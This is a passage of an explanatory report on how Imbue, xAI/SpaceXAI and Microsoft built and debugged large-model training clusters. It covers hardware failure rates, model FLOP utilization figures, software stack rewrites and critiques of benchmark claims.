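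Before its health checks were good enough, Imbue sometimes had to find a bad machine by elimination. If a job on 48 machines kept failing, its engineers split it into six jobs of eight machines each, and then into eight jobs of six. Usually one job failed in each round, and the machine that had been in both was probably faulty.

A run could also become slow without failing. The engineers learned to guess the cause from the way MFU behaved.

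| MFU compared with the expected level | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Below 10% from the start | A dead switch, or a bad connection between a GPU and its network card |
| About 30% from the start | Wrong settings for direct transfers between GPUs and the network |
| 60% to 80% from the start | A faulty or degraded network link |
| Gradual decline, with full recovery after a restart | Automatic memory clean-up running at different times on different machines |
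| A good start, then frequent drops to 70% | Overheating or power supply problems |

The gradual decline is a fault that a small test would hardly reveal. A program periodically pauses to free memory it no longer needs. When hundreds of processes do this at different times, each pause holds up all the other processes. Imbue scheduled the clean-up for the same moment on every machine, and the decline disappeared.

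### Fifteen failures a week

Imbue gives a rule of thumb for clusters with the newest hardware, which is that about 3% of the machines break every week. For 511 machines this means:

0.03 × 511 ≈ 15 failures a week

168 hours ÷ 15.3 ≈ 11 hours between failures

If failures were independent, a run using the whole cluster would stop about every 11 hours. If every machine had the same 3% chance of failing each week, about four in five would fail at least once a year.

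But Imbue found that the failures were concentrated in a small number of machines, which broke again and again, in different ways, until someone repaired them properly. Suppose ten such machines cause 12 of the 15 weekly failures. Removing them shrinks the cluster by 2% but leaves only about three failures a week, or one every 56 hours. If the failures were evenly spread, removing ten machines would make almost no difference.

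Imbue therefore built up what it called a "golden" set of machines that it knew to be reliable. For each run, it liked to have 10% to 20% more machines than it needed, so that it could replace a broken one and restart quickly. It could use almost any working subset because the network connected every machine closely with every other.

The 11 hours are based on a 3% rate that Albrecht told Latent Space came from other groups. He said Imbue's own rate was "quite a bit lower", probably because his team had traced so many failures to their root cause. The 3% rule is also a poor guide to any particular provider, since the rate after the early phase ranges from 0.5% to 24% in Reka's figures.

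### A small team with large suppliers

About a dozen people worked on Imbue's model, three to six of them on infrastructure, depending on the week. That does not include the many people at Dell, NVIDIA and the data centre company H5 who helped to connect and repair the machines. The cluster had about 12,000 cables, with about 24,000 ends to plug in correctly. Imbue also used parts of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed in its training software.

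Albrecht preferred to deal with suppliers directly. When he found a fault in the firmware, he could ask Dell to fix it, whereas a customer of a large cloud company might only be able to restart the job and hope for a different machine. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, said in the same interview that his group used six or seven clouds and tried to standardise its software across them. He still had to discuss power contracts and bad batches of cables with the providers, and thieves twice stole his network cables before delivery to the data centre.

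Imbue released its health checks, its modified communication library and other scripts. Albrecht warned that much of the company's tooling was specific to one cluster, so another group could not simply install it. He thought a second H100 cluster would take Imbue much less time, even with machines from a different manufacturer, but he expected its next cluster to be perhaps ten times as large and to use a different chip.

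It is hard to say how long all this took. Imbue says it trained the model in "a few months", but it also mentions its first few months on the cluster, when the health checks were still incomplete. When the interviewer asked Albrecht for a reasonable timeline for such a project, he talked about the size of his team instead.

The final training run probably took up a small part of the project's time. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* (2024) reports training on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. If each H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the whole cluster could complete the run in about six days at 40% MFU.

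Imbue also used a lot of computation where Reka had relied on instinct. It trained thousands of small models and used a program called CARBS to work out how the settings should change with model size. Most such programs look for the best settings for a fixed amount of computation. CARBS also models how much computation each trial needs, so it can show how the best learning rate or number of layers changes as the amount of computation grows. According to Albrecht, the team trained a single model of about 14 billion parameters to check the prediction, found that the result matched it, and went straight to 70 billion. Imbue says this first attempt had no sudden jumps in the loss.

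This suggests that a group can make up for some missing intuition with systematic experiments, if it has enough chips. Imbue had 4,088 H100s in one place, while Reka spent much of its first year with about 500 A100s.

Imbue's claims about its model's performance warrant more caution than Reka's. Imbue reported that its model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice reasoning tests, but it had fine-tuned its model on these tests and compared it with an untuned GPT-4o that had to answer without working through the problem first. Imbue acknowledges that GPT-4o could do better. The comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B is fairer, because Imbue fine-tuned that model as well. Imbue's model nearly matched it with less than a seventh of the pre-training data. Imbue never released its model's weights, so outsiders could not check either result.

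### After the first models

Reka still trains models, but its aims have changed. In July 2025 it raised $110 million from investors including NVIDIA and Snowflake, according to the company. The latest version of Reka Flash that month still had 21 billion parameters, and Reka compared it with other models of similar size (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In June 2026 Reka merged with Moonvalley, another AI company, and it now concentrates on models for robots and other uses in the physical world (Reka, 2026).

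Reka's newest model, Rho-1, has 19 billion parameters and handles text, images, video and robot control. gen-ai.news' *Reka AI's omni-model Rho-1 handles text, images, video, and robot control* (2026) reports that training took about three months on 320 H100s. Reka had about 5,000 GPUs in early 2024. Tay has returned to Google DeepMind, according to his website.

Imbue moved further from pre-training. AI Engineer's *Beyond the Prototype* reports that in 2026 Imbue turned to small teams that build open tools for programmers who work with AI agents. Imbue's posts from June 2025 to early March 2026 are mostly about such tools, policy, and improving code automatically. None of their titles announces a successor to the 70-billion-parameter model.

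## xAI: a model in four months, and years of work on efficiency

Elon Musk's company xAI, which started in 2023, had about 500,000 GPUs by 2026, compared with the few thousand that Reka and Imbue used. It released its first model quickly and built its data centres unusually fast, but apparently got much less out of its chips than competitors did. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI.

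### From incorporation to Grok-1

xAI presented its first large model, Grok-1, on 3 November 2023. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company claimed to have developed the model over the previous four months, which would put the start in early July, around the time Musk introduced xAI to the public. But xAI was incorporated on 9 March, just under eight months before the announcement. The end date is also debatable, because xAI at first offered the model only to a limited number of users in the United States. Subscribers to X, Musk's social network, got it on 7 December, nine months after incorporation.

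Training took about two of the four months. By August xAI had a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters. The company said Grok-0 performed nearly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B with half the training resources. Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters in total.

By xAI's own measurements, Grok-1 was better than GPT-3.5 and worse than GPT-4, which was then eight months old.

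| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.5% | 23.9% | 42.5% |

xAI admitted that some of these questions could have been in its training data. It therefore also graded the models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, published after it had collected the data. The order was the same, with 41% for GPT-3.5, 59% for Grok-1 and 68% for GPT-4.

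The founders had experience with this kind of work. Seven of Musk's eleven co-founders had worked at Google or DeepMind: Igor Babuschkin (also OpenAI), Manuel Kroiss, Yuhuai Wu, Christian Szegedy, Toby Pohlen (also Microsoft), Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, Greg Yang from Microsoft Research and Ross Nordeen from Tesla. Jimmy Ba was a professor at the University of Toronto.

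Their background may explain some of their software choices. xAI built its training stack on Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines; Rust, a programming language; and JAX, Google's open library for training calculations. Reka's founders had abandoned their Google frameworks because these had little support elsewhere. But JAX also runs on NVIDIA's chips, so xAI's founders could keep using a tool many of them probably knew. They picked Rust because it prevents many common bugs and the team was too small to spend its time on maintenance.

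In the announcement, xAI also claimed "a high Model Flop Utilization" but gave no number. It described synchronising tens of thousands of GPUs for months, but listed runs on tens of thousands of chips as a requirement for the next model, so Grok-1's two-month run was probably smaller. The run shows that xAI could train a competitive model soon after the company started, but not how efficiently.

### What the 122 days cover

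xAI's next big project was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. When it came online at the start of September 2024, Musk wrote that the team had finished it in 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. The company says in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect 24 months.

Counting back 122 days from Musk's post gives a start in early May, which agrees with xAI's own timeline. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and network, says the 122 days covered both the supercomputer and the building around it, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July, about 80 days into the project. If he and NVIDIA meant the same event, the first rack arrived in early July, and the project continued for another six weeks after training began.

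According to Lockwood's notes on the cluster, xAI leased a former appliance factory, so the 122 days do not include putting up a building. They presumably also leave out the search for a site and the negotiations for chips. xAI already had the training software, which it had used for earlier versions of Grok. The first model trained on Colossus was Grok 3. Musk had aimed for December, but xAI announced it in February 2025, about nine and a half months after construction began.

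The GPUs may not all have formed one machine at first. NVIDIA describes a single three-tier network with no data loss from colliding traffic. But Lockwood notes that the GPUs are in four halls of 25,000 each, and mentions rumours that xAI did not design the halls to run as a single system. If the rumours are right, xAI built four separate clusters in the 122 days rather than one. Each would still have had about six times as many GPUs as Imbue's cluster.

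xAI then doubled Colossus to about 200,000 GPUs and says this took 92 days. The two periods add up to 214 days, but the company's timeline gives 276 days from the start of work in May 2024 to the full 200,000 in February 2025. The two advertised figures therefore omit about two months between the building phases.

### Power from gas turbines

Electricity was harder to get than floor space. Lockwood notes that in July 2024 the site had only 8 megawatts of power, and its substation could supply at most 50. xAI requested enough to bring the total to 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts for each of the 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, 8 megawatts would run about 5,300 GPUs, and 50 megawatts about 33,000.

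By September the company was running portable gas generators instead of waiting for grid power. It used Megapacks, large batteries made by Tesla, to smooth the swings in power demand. The generators caused a dispute in Memphis, where air pollution had already exceeded the national standard for three years in a row.

The company used the same method for its second site, Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that it bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025. By 22 August they had counted 119 chillers there, enough, by their estimate, to cool about 110,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. They say Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install as much cooling capacity. But this comparison doesn't cover working clusters, and xAI still had to raise the money for the chips.

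For power, xAI bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and rented gas turbines. Mississippi's regulators let it run the turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. SpaceX plans to buy another $2.8 billion worth of turbines, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction*.

xAI was clearly very good at building quickly, but a new group could not copy all of it. It would need a suitable empty building, a supplier willing to deliver 100,000 chips within weeks, and regulators who tolerate turbines without the usual permits. It would also need a great deal of money. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, puts capital spending in its AI business at $12.7 billion for 2025 and $7.7 billion for the first three months of 2026.

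### What an MFU of 11% could mean

In spring 2026, Business Insider and then The Information reported on an internal xAI memo. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the time. A person who had seen the memo's data said xAI's MFU (useful computation as a share of the chips' peak) had been around 11% in recent weeks. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but called 11% appallingly low.

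If the figure applies to the whole fleet, a competitor at 40% could do the same work with far fewer chips:

500,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 137,500 GPUs

xAI would then have had 362,500 GPUs more than an efficient developer needed for the same amount of computation. The calculation treats all the chips as equally fast, although xAI owned several generations.

It is unclear, however, whether the 11% describes the whole fleet or a single training run. For a fleet, the figure combines two things:

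fleet-wide MFU = share of capacity in use for training × average MFU of the training runs

Suppose xAI's runs reached a respectable 35%. A fleet-wide 11% would then mean that, on average, 31% of its capacity was training, while the rest was idle, broken or serving finished models to users. xAI could fix much of that with better scheduling. If instead a single large run reached only 11%, the chips were assigned to training but spent most of their time waiting for data or doing work that the figure does not count. xAI would then have to change the training software or the network.

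The Information's explanation points towards idle chips. It describes training as "bursty", because researchers start a large experiment and then leave the chips less busy while they study the results. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a short summary of the article, mentions both intermittent training and network delays when tens of thousands of GPUs synchronise. It adds that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to make their usage look better. If so, part of the 11% was also wasted.

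gentic.news reports that xAI's MFU with JAX was below 10%, even though NVIDIA's JAX team had given xAI priority for two years. That would point to slow runs, but the site is a weak source and does not explain how anyone measured the number. A better reason to suspect the runs is that xAI decided to replace its training software. A faster framework does little for chips that sit idle while researchers decide what to do next.

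Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* mistakes the 11% for the share of chips in use and concludes that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000. But that is how many GPUs the work would take if they ran at their theoretical peak, which no developer achieves. By the article's reasoning, Google and Meta, which it puts at 43% to 46%, would be leaving more than half of their chips unused.

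The 40% benchmark may also be too strict for recent models. Reflection AI's Beam, a mixture-of-experts model trained on new chips, averaged 18%. xAI's 11% is still low by comparison, but the gap is much smaller. The percentage also depends on which peak speed the developer divides by, since a GPU's peak is higher for less precise arithmetic. xAI has not published how it calculated its figure.

Inefficiency on this scale has a large opportunity cost, because xAI could rent out the chips that its own runs waste. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing on an agreement with its rival Anthropic, which rents capacity at both Colossus sites. After a discounted start in May and June 2026, Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX's AI business spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.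 The filing does not link the deal to low utilization.

### Replacing JAX with C

On 28 May 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had "almost finished" version 1.0 of a new training stack in C, a language that gives programmers close control over the hardware. According to his post, which a user copied to Hacker News, the engineers had fitted the software exactly to a cluster of 220,000 GB300s, among NVIDIA's newest chips, with 800-gigabit-per-second network cards. The software relied heavily on pipeline parallelism, which needs relatively little communication between chips. Musk said the "potential speed improvement" over JAX for large runs was more than tenfold.

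That cannot be a tenfold improvement on an MFU of 11%, because on the same chips and with the same kind of arithmetic, it would bring utilization to 110% of the theoretical peak. Raising MFU from 11% to 40% would make training 3.6 times as fast. Musk gave no baseline, so he may have meant a comparison with a JAX run across all 220,000 GPUs, where utilization could be far lower than 11%. He could also have included a switch to less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster.

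International Business Times Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster* raises another doubt, based on Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. If the delays that a rewrite can remove take up 60% of each training step, removing them all makes training 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require them to take up 90%.

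Software written specifically for a cluster with 220,000 identical chips and a certain network may need much more rework for the next cluster than a general framework such as JAX would.

There is little evidence that AI wrote any of the new code. gentic.news says xAI was reportedly developing the C stack with Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, which writes and edits software largely on its own. The site gives no details, and Musk's May post does not mention it. Even if the report is right, nobody outside the company knows how much of the code the agent wrote or whether it saved the engineers time.

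The new stack has also taken longer than Musk suggested. He confirmed in May that Grok 5 would use it, but the SpaceX filing described Grok 5 as already training at Colossus 2 that month, before version 1.0 of the stack was complete, so at least the first part of that run presumably used the old software. In late June Musk promised that the rewrite would speed Grok up within three months (Дорошенко, *Прощавай, Python*, in Ukrainian).

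In the meantime the company released other models. It trained Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, on tens of thousands of GB300s, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the data, optimizer and reinforcement learning tasks used to train the next version, but doesn't mention the C stack.

The clearest sign of progress was another statement by Musk, which EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) dates to 10 November. He said his engineers had "dumped" JAX and SGLang, an open program for running finished models, and rewritten all the software for reinforcement learning and inference in C and C++. This "took some extra time", in his words, and was one reason for the delay of Grok 4.8. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a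 full C++ stack rewrite* goes further in its title than Musk did, since he named only reinforcement learning and inference. He did not say whether the model's pre-training, which was already complete, had also run on the new code.

SpaceXAI appears to have replaced a large part of its software more than three years after xAI started. But it has not published an MFU figure or a comparison of training speed before and after the change, so no public evidence supports the tenfold claim.

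### Grok and its competitors in 2026

Grok caught up despite the low utilization. SpaceX claims in its prospectus that Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, within two years of its first model. That would be by November 2025, at most 32 months after xAI's incorporation. GPQA Diamond is only one test, but the results for Grok 4.6, released on 12 August 2026, cover more kinds of work. SpaceXAI compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

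| Test | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (nine tests combined) | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (professional work) | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (programming) | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (tasks on a command line) | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

SpaceXAI chose the tests and took its competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports or from public results. Even so, Grok 4.6 matched the other two models on the combined index and beat them on professional work, though it was clearly behind on Terminal-Bench. The previous version, Grok 4.5, had scored 56 on the index only five weeks earlier.

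The company released Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Competitors have also released newer models since August, so the table does not show whether Grok has kept its place. In November, Grok 4.8 was still in reinforcement learning, and Musk said its test scores were starting to climb.

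## Microsoft and Meta: rich companies that rebuilt their training stacks

Microsoft and Meta already had money, chips and data centres when they set out to build new training stacks. They still needed the software, the data and the team, so their timelines are a better guide than a start-up's to how long those take to put together. Both companies also had relevant experience, since Microsoft had written DeepSpeed and Meta had trained OPT-175B and several generations of Llama.

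### Microsoft's path to MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI began in March 2024, when Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft to lead a new consumer products unit. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the same deal brought over several researchers from Inflection, the start-up he had founded. One of them, Karén Simonyan, became chief scientist.

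Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match a person at most cognitive tasks) and capped the computation it could use to train any model. Goldman and Kahn do not give the size of the cap, but Suleyman told them it was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*. On 6 November Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team, which included people hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Simonyan and other senior researchers shifted their work to the team.

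Microsoft had trained large models before then despite the cap. In August 2025, 17 months after the unit began, Microsoft showed MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* says that Microsoft's large models from that month fell short of the competition. MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026, 27 months after the unit began. Microsoft presented it with six other models at its Build conference and at first offered it only in private preview (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026*, 2026). By 12 August it was in public preview, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

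If serious work on the stack began in late 2024, Microsoft took about 19 months to produce MAI-Thinking-1. Counting from the announcement of the superintelligence team gives seven months, which is too short because Suleyman said in November 2025 that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency for "the past year or so". A figure of 27 months is probably too long, because the unit also ran consumer products and the contract limited its ambitions.

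Microsoft also deliberately chose some slower methods. It used no text written by language models in pre-training, no open training datasets and no distillation from other companies' models, although Microsoft AI concedes that a model acquires abilities faster by imitation. Its engineers processed every source themselves, from web pages to books, producing 29.2 trillion unique tokens. The model trained on 30 trillion tokens, going through the mathematics data about five times and the code about twice, but only around half of the general web text. A company willing to use open datasets and distillation could have avoided some of this work.

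Choosing the data mixture took experiments at several scales. A mixture with more science and mathematics did better than one with more code in small models, but worse in a model with 23 billion active parameters. A group that had only enough compute for the small tests would have picked the wrong mixture.

### How YOLO deals with failures

Microsoft's training framework is called YOLO, for "You Only Launch Once", but Microsoft did not gamble as Reka had with its "yolo runs".

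In YOLO, engineers label each array of numbers in the model to show how it should be split across chips. They still add the necessary communication between chips themselves, because a framework that inserted it automatically could make chips wait for one another without anyone noticing.

Like Reflection AI, Microsoft split experts only across GPUs in the same rack. For pre-training, it placed eight of the model's 512 experts on each of 64 GPUs and used data parallelism between racks. Each rack has 72 GPUs, which left eight as spares.

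Saving a checkpoint usually makes the GPUs wait while their machines write terabytes to storage. YOLO first copies the checkpoint from the GPUs to the machines' ordinary memory, which is much quicker, and then lets training continue while a separate process writes the copy to storage. YOLO can start the next checkpoint as soon as that write finishes, so little work has to be repeated after a failure. The saving code began as a PyTorch library, but Microsoft AI rewrote most of it and cut both the saving time and the memory overhead by more than a factor of ten.

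After a failure, standby processes that are already running replace the broken ones. Many GPUs need the same parts of the checkpoint, and thousands of simultaneous reads could overload a storage server, so the software reads each shared part from storage once and passes it on over the GPU network. The software also has to handle problems that a team usually discovers only when they happen. On GB200 machines, for example, memory left over from the previous attempt can make the new one crash, and the one after that, unless the software clears the operating system's caches.

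Identical runs in YOLO give identical results, so the engineers can check whether a recovery worked. A restarted run repeats the steps since its last checkpoint, and the engineers compare the loss in these steps with the earlier values. To keep the results identical, Microsoft had to turn off a network hardware feature that combines gradients faster but not always in the same order.

Microsoft requires each machine to pass long tests, alone and with the rest of its rack, before it can join a training run. A repaired machine has to repeat them all. Imbue had found that a small number of machines caused most of its failures, and the repeated tests keep such machines from returning after a superficial repair.

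### Why each new design lowered MFU

MAI-Base-1, the pre-trained model behind MAI-Thinking-1, was the fifth major version of Microsoft's design. The first was a prototype on H100s. Microsoft AI gives the MFU of each of the four later versions before and after its engineers adapted the stack to it. The last column, "efficiency gain", shows how much more computation version 2 would need to reach the same quality.

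| Version | Main change | GB200s | MFU before fixes | MFU after fixes | Efficiency gain over version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Move to GB200s | 4,096 | 18% | 22% | 1.00 |
| 3 | Every token reaches its experts | 4,096 | 22% | 22% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 512 experts instead of 192 | 8,192 | 16% | 20% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 35 billion active parameters instead of 23 billion | 8,192 | 18% | 20% | 1.69 |

In version 2, the GPUs lost time exchanging data between racks, running slow attention code, and preparing tokens for their experts. Letting the network cards read directly from GPU memory made training about 1.1 times as fast. The open attention software of the time was slow on GB200s if it had to give identical results on every run, so Microsoft wrote its own and gained another 6%. A different way of storing gradients freed memory, so the GPUs had to repeat fewer calculations, which added 3%. The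 engineers also rewrote the code that prepares tokens, which had used only a tenth of the available memory speed, and gained another 3%. These gains multiply to 1.24, enough to raise MFU from 18% to 22%.

Each expert in version 2 had a fixed number of places for tokens. It skipped any tokens beyond that number, and the GPU still did arithmetic on any places left empty. Version 3 removed the fixed number and the wasted arithmetic, but the GPUs then had to exchange token counts before they could exchange the tokens themselves. Microsoft overlapped this extra step with other work, and MFU stayed at 22%.

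The fourth version caused the largest drop. It had many more experts, sent each token to eight of them instead of four, and compressed the tokens before sending them to keep the traffic manageable. The matrix multiplications became so small that the time the CPU took to launch each one began to matter. Microsoft also doubled the number of GPUs, so the new design may not account for the whole fall from 22% to 16%. FlashAttention-4, a new release of the open attention software, made training 1.14 times as fast. Most of the remaining improvement came from reducing delays on the CPU.

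Version 5 was so large that it strained the GPUs' memory. At first, each GPU kept only its own share of the parameters and fetched the others as needed, which made the second half of every step wait for the network. The engineers then moved some intermediate results to the machines' ordinary memory. That freed enough GPU memory to keep the fetched parameters for longer, and MFU rose from 18% to 20%.

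After all this work, MFU was slightly lower than in version 2, yet Microsoft was getting more out of its chips. Multiplying MFU by the efficiency gain gives a rough measure of progress per GPU:

version 2: 22 × 1.00 = 22

version 3: 22 × 1.40 = 30.8

version 4 before fixes: 16 × 1.69 = 27.0

version 4 after fixes: 20 × 1.69 = 33.8

With the fixes, version 4 was 10% better than its predecessor, but without them it would have been 12% worse despite its better design. The final design made each GPU about 54% more productive than version 2 had. These figures are approximate because the efficiency gains come from comparing models of several sizes and include changes the table leaves out.

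Even the layout of the model depended on the stack. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts in every layer, but Microsoft alternates layers with experts and ordinary layers. One version with experts in every layer needed about 3% less computation for the same quality, but it ran so much more slowly that its efficiency measured by time was only 0.82. A company with different chips or better software for running the experts might choose to put them in every layer.

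### Three weeks of pre-training

The final run used 8,192 GB200s at one site and had a goodput of 90.0%, with 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours are the other 10%, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, and would have taken about 459 hours without failures or slowdowns.

The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token allows a check. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters, and Microsoft puts the peak speed of a GB200 at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second:

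6 × 34.7×10^9 × 30×10^12 ≈ 6.25×10^24 FLOP

6.25×10^24 ÷ (8,192 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.20) ≈ 1.52 million seconds ≈ 424 hours

That is 35 hours less than the 459. The likely reason is attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Microsoft counts attention in its MFU, but the simple estimate leaves it out. Attention covers up to 16,384 tokens in 13 of the 78 layers and up to 512 in the rest. A rough count based on these dimensions adds about 8% to the arithmetic and brings the estimate to 459 hours. The match is partly luck, because the 20% is rounded, but it suggests that the published numbers are consistent.

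At that pace, each GPU processed about 2,200 tokens per second. (One commentary on the run gives 2.2 million, which is a thousand times too many.)

Slowdowns from causes such as checkpoints, network problems and a shortage of memory accounted for 18 hours, the largest part of the overhead. The run made no steps for another 14 hours and spent 6.5 hours repeating steps after restarts. Microsoft AI gives this last item as 15% of the overhead, but 6.5 of the 51 hours is 13%. About 12.5 hours remain after these three items.

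OPT-175B's run had lost over 40% of its time with about an eighth as many GPUs as MAI-Base-1. Unlike OPT-175B, MAI-Base-1 also recovered from several early jumps in training loss without intervention.

Microsoft's MFU of 20% overstates the stack's efficiency, though it is nearly twice the 11% reported for xAI. Microsoft calculates MFU from the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers (BF16), but much of the training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers (FP8), which a GB200 can process about twice as fast. Training involves three large matrix multiplications for each layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and Microsoft ran two of the three in FP8. If all three ran at the chip's peak for their number format, Microsoft's method would give an MFU of 150%. Microsoft therefore reached about 13% of what the chips could theoretically do with that mix of formats.

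The choice of peak also affects the comparison with Reflection AI, which used 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second for Beam. With Microsoft's higher figure, Beam's steady MFU would be 19% instead of 21%. If the two companies' chips are equally fast, their stacks ran at almost the same speed between failures, and the main difference was how much time they lost to failures and recovery.

The run took up little of the project's total time. Microsoft had earlier trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, which takes about two-thirds as much computation as this run. Both runs together would take around five weeks on the final cluster, while the whole project took at least 19 months.

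### Reinforcement learning and its collapses

Reinforcement learning gave Microsoft more trouble than pre-training. Its largest job used 4,864 GB300s, of which 4,096 only generated attempts at the tasks. If one of these machines breaks, the others do not have to stop, as they would in pre-training. Rocket, Microsoft's framework for this phase, sends the interrupted request to another server and restarts the faulty one. The whole job still restarts if there are too many failures. Another check looks for training that has stopped making progress even though every process seems healthy.

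The early collapses caused by numerical differences between the training and inference software were harder to fix. Microsoft AI found that returning to an earlier checkpoint, as OPT's engineers had done, often failed, because the parameters had been damaged long before anyone could see it.

Microsoft solved this by starting again from a fresh pre-trained model and training it on about a million successful answers from the failed run. The new model learned most of what the old one could do, without the numerical problems. Microsoft used the same method whenever a better pre-trained model became available, so the reinforcement learning team could begin before the final version was ready. Engineers later made collapses rarer by using BF16 for both training and inference and by reusing the inference software's choice of experts during training.

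### The outside software in a "from scratch" stack

Microsoft AI describes its aim as "self-sufficiency across the entire stack". It wrote YOLO and Rocket itself, but both rely on a good deal of software from elsewhere.

| Part of the stack | Outside software |
|---|---|
| Basis of the training framework | PyTorch, including parts of its checkpoint library |
| Programs for the GPUs | NVIDIA's CUDA and CUTLASS, Triton, FlashAttention-4 |
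| Communication between GPUs | NVIDIA's NCCL, DeepSeek's DeepEP |
| Running and scheduling jobs | Kubernetes, Kueue, Ray |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | SGLang and its router, DeepSeek's tool for balancing experts |
| Monitoring | Prometheus, Datadog |
| Splitting text into tokens | OpenAI's o200k_base |

Microsoft could replace some of these components easily, but others affected the model's design. DeepEP, which exchanges tokens between experts, accepts only data whose width is divisible by 512, so Microsoft reduced the width of its compressed tokens from 3,328 to 3,072. It also kept OpenAI's tokenizer because its tools already worked with it, although Microsoft's own tokenizer had sometimes produced better models.

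A new group could download most of the software in the table for free, but not the twenty or more improvements that kept MFU at about 20%. Microsoft's descriptions of those improvements would shorten the search for them. The group would also lack Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, which gave Microsoft early access to OpenAI's best models and rights to its intellectual property throughout the project. Nothing in the technical report suggests that YOLO contains OpenAI's code, but few newcomers could compare their work with a leading developer's.

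### How good the model was

Microsoft AI places MAI-Thinking-1 among the strongest models of similar size. The scores below come from Microsoft AI's own comparison, which uses other companies' published figures for their models.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
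| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 46.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 84.2% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.5% | 90.1% |

The model is level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, as the announcement emphasises, but Opus was the weakest of the four competitors on this test. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Microsoft's model on all three tests, and the original Kimi K2 was about the same size as MAI-Base-1. Microsoft attributes the low score on Terminal-Bench to not having trained the model specifically for such tasks.

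In blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and preferred Sonnet in 45%. MAI-Thinking-1 lost to Opus 4.6, 43% to 52%. Microsoft paid an outside company, Surge AI, for the raters but selected the tasks itself.

The pre-trained model did better than these results suggest. Microsoft measured how well several base models could predict text that none of them had seen, including YOLO's source code. MAI-Base-1 came second to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters, and ahead of Kimi K2 in all four categories. This suggests Microsoft had largely caught up in pre-training but was further behind in the later stages.

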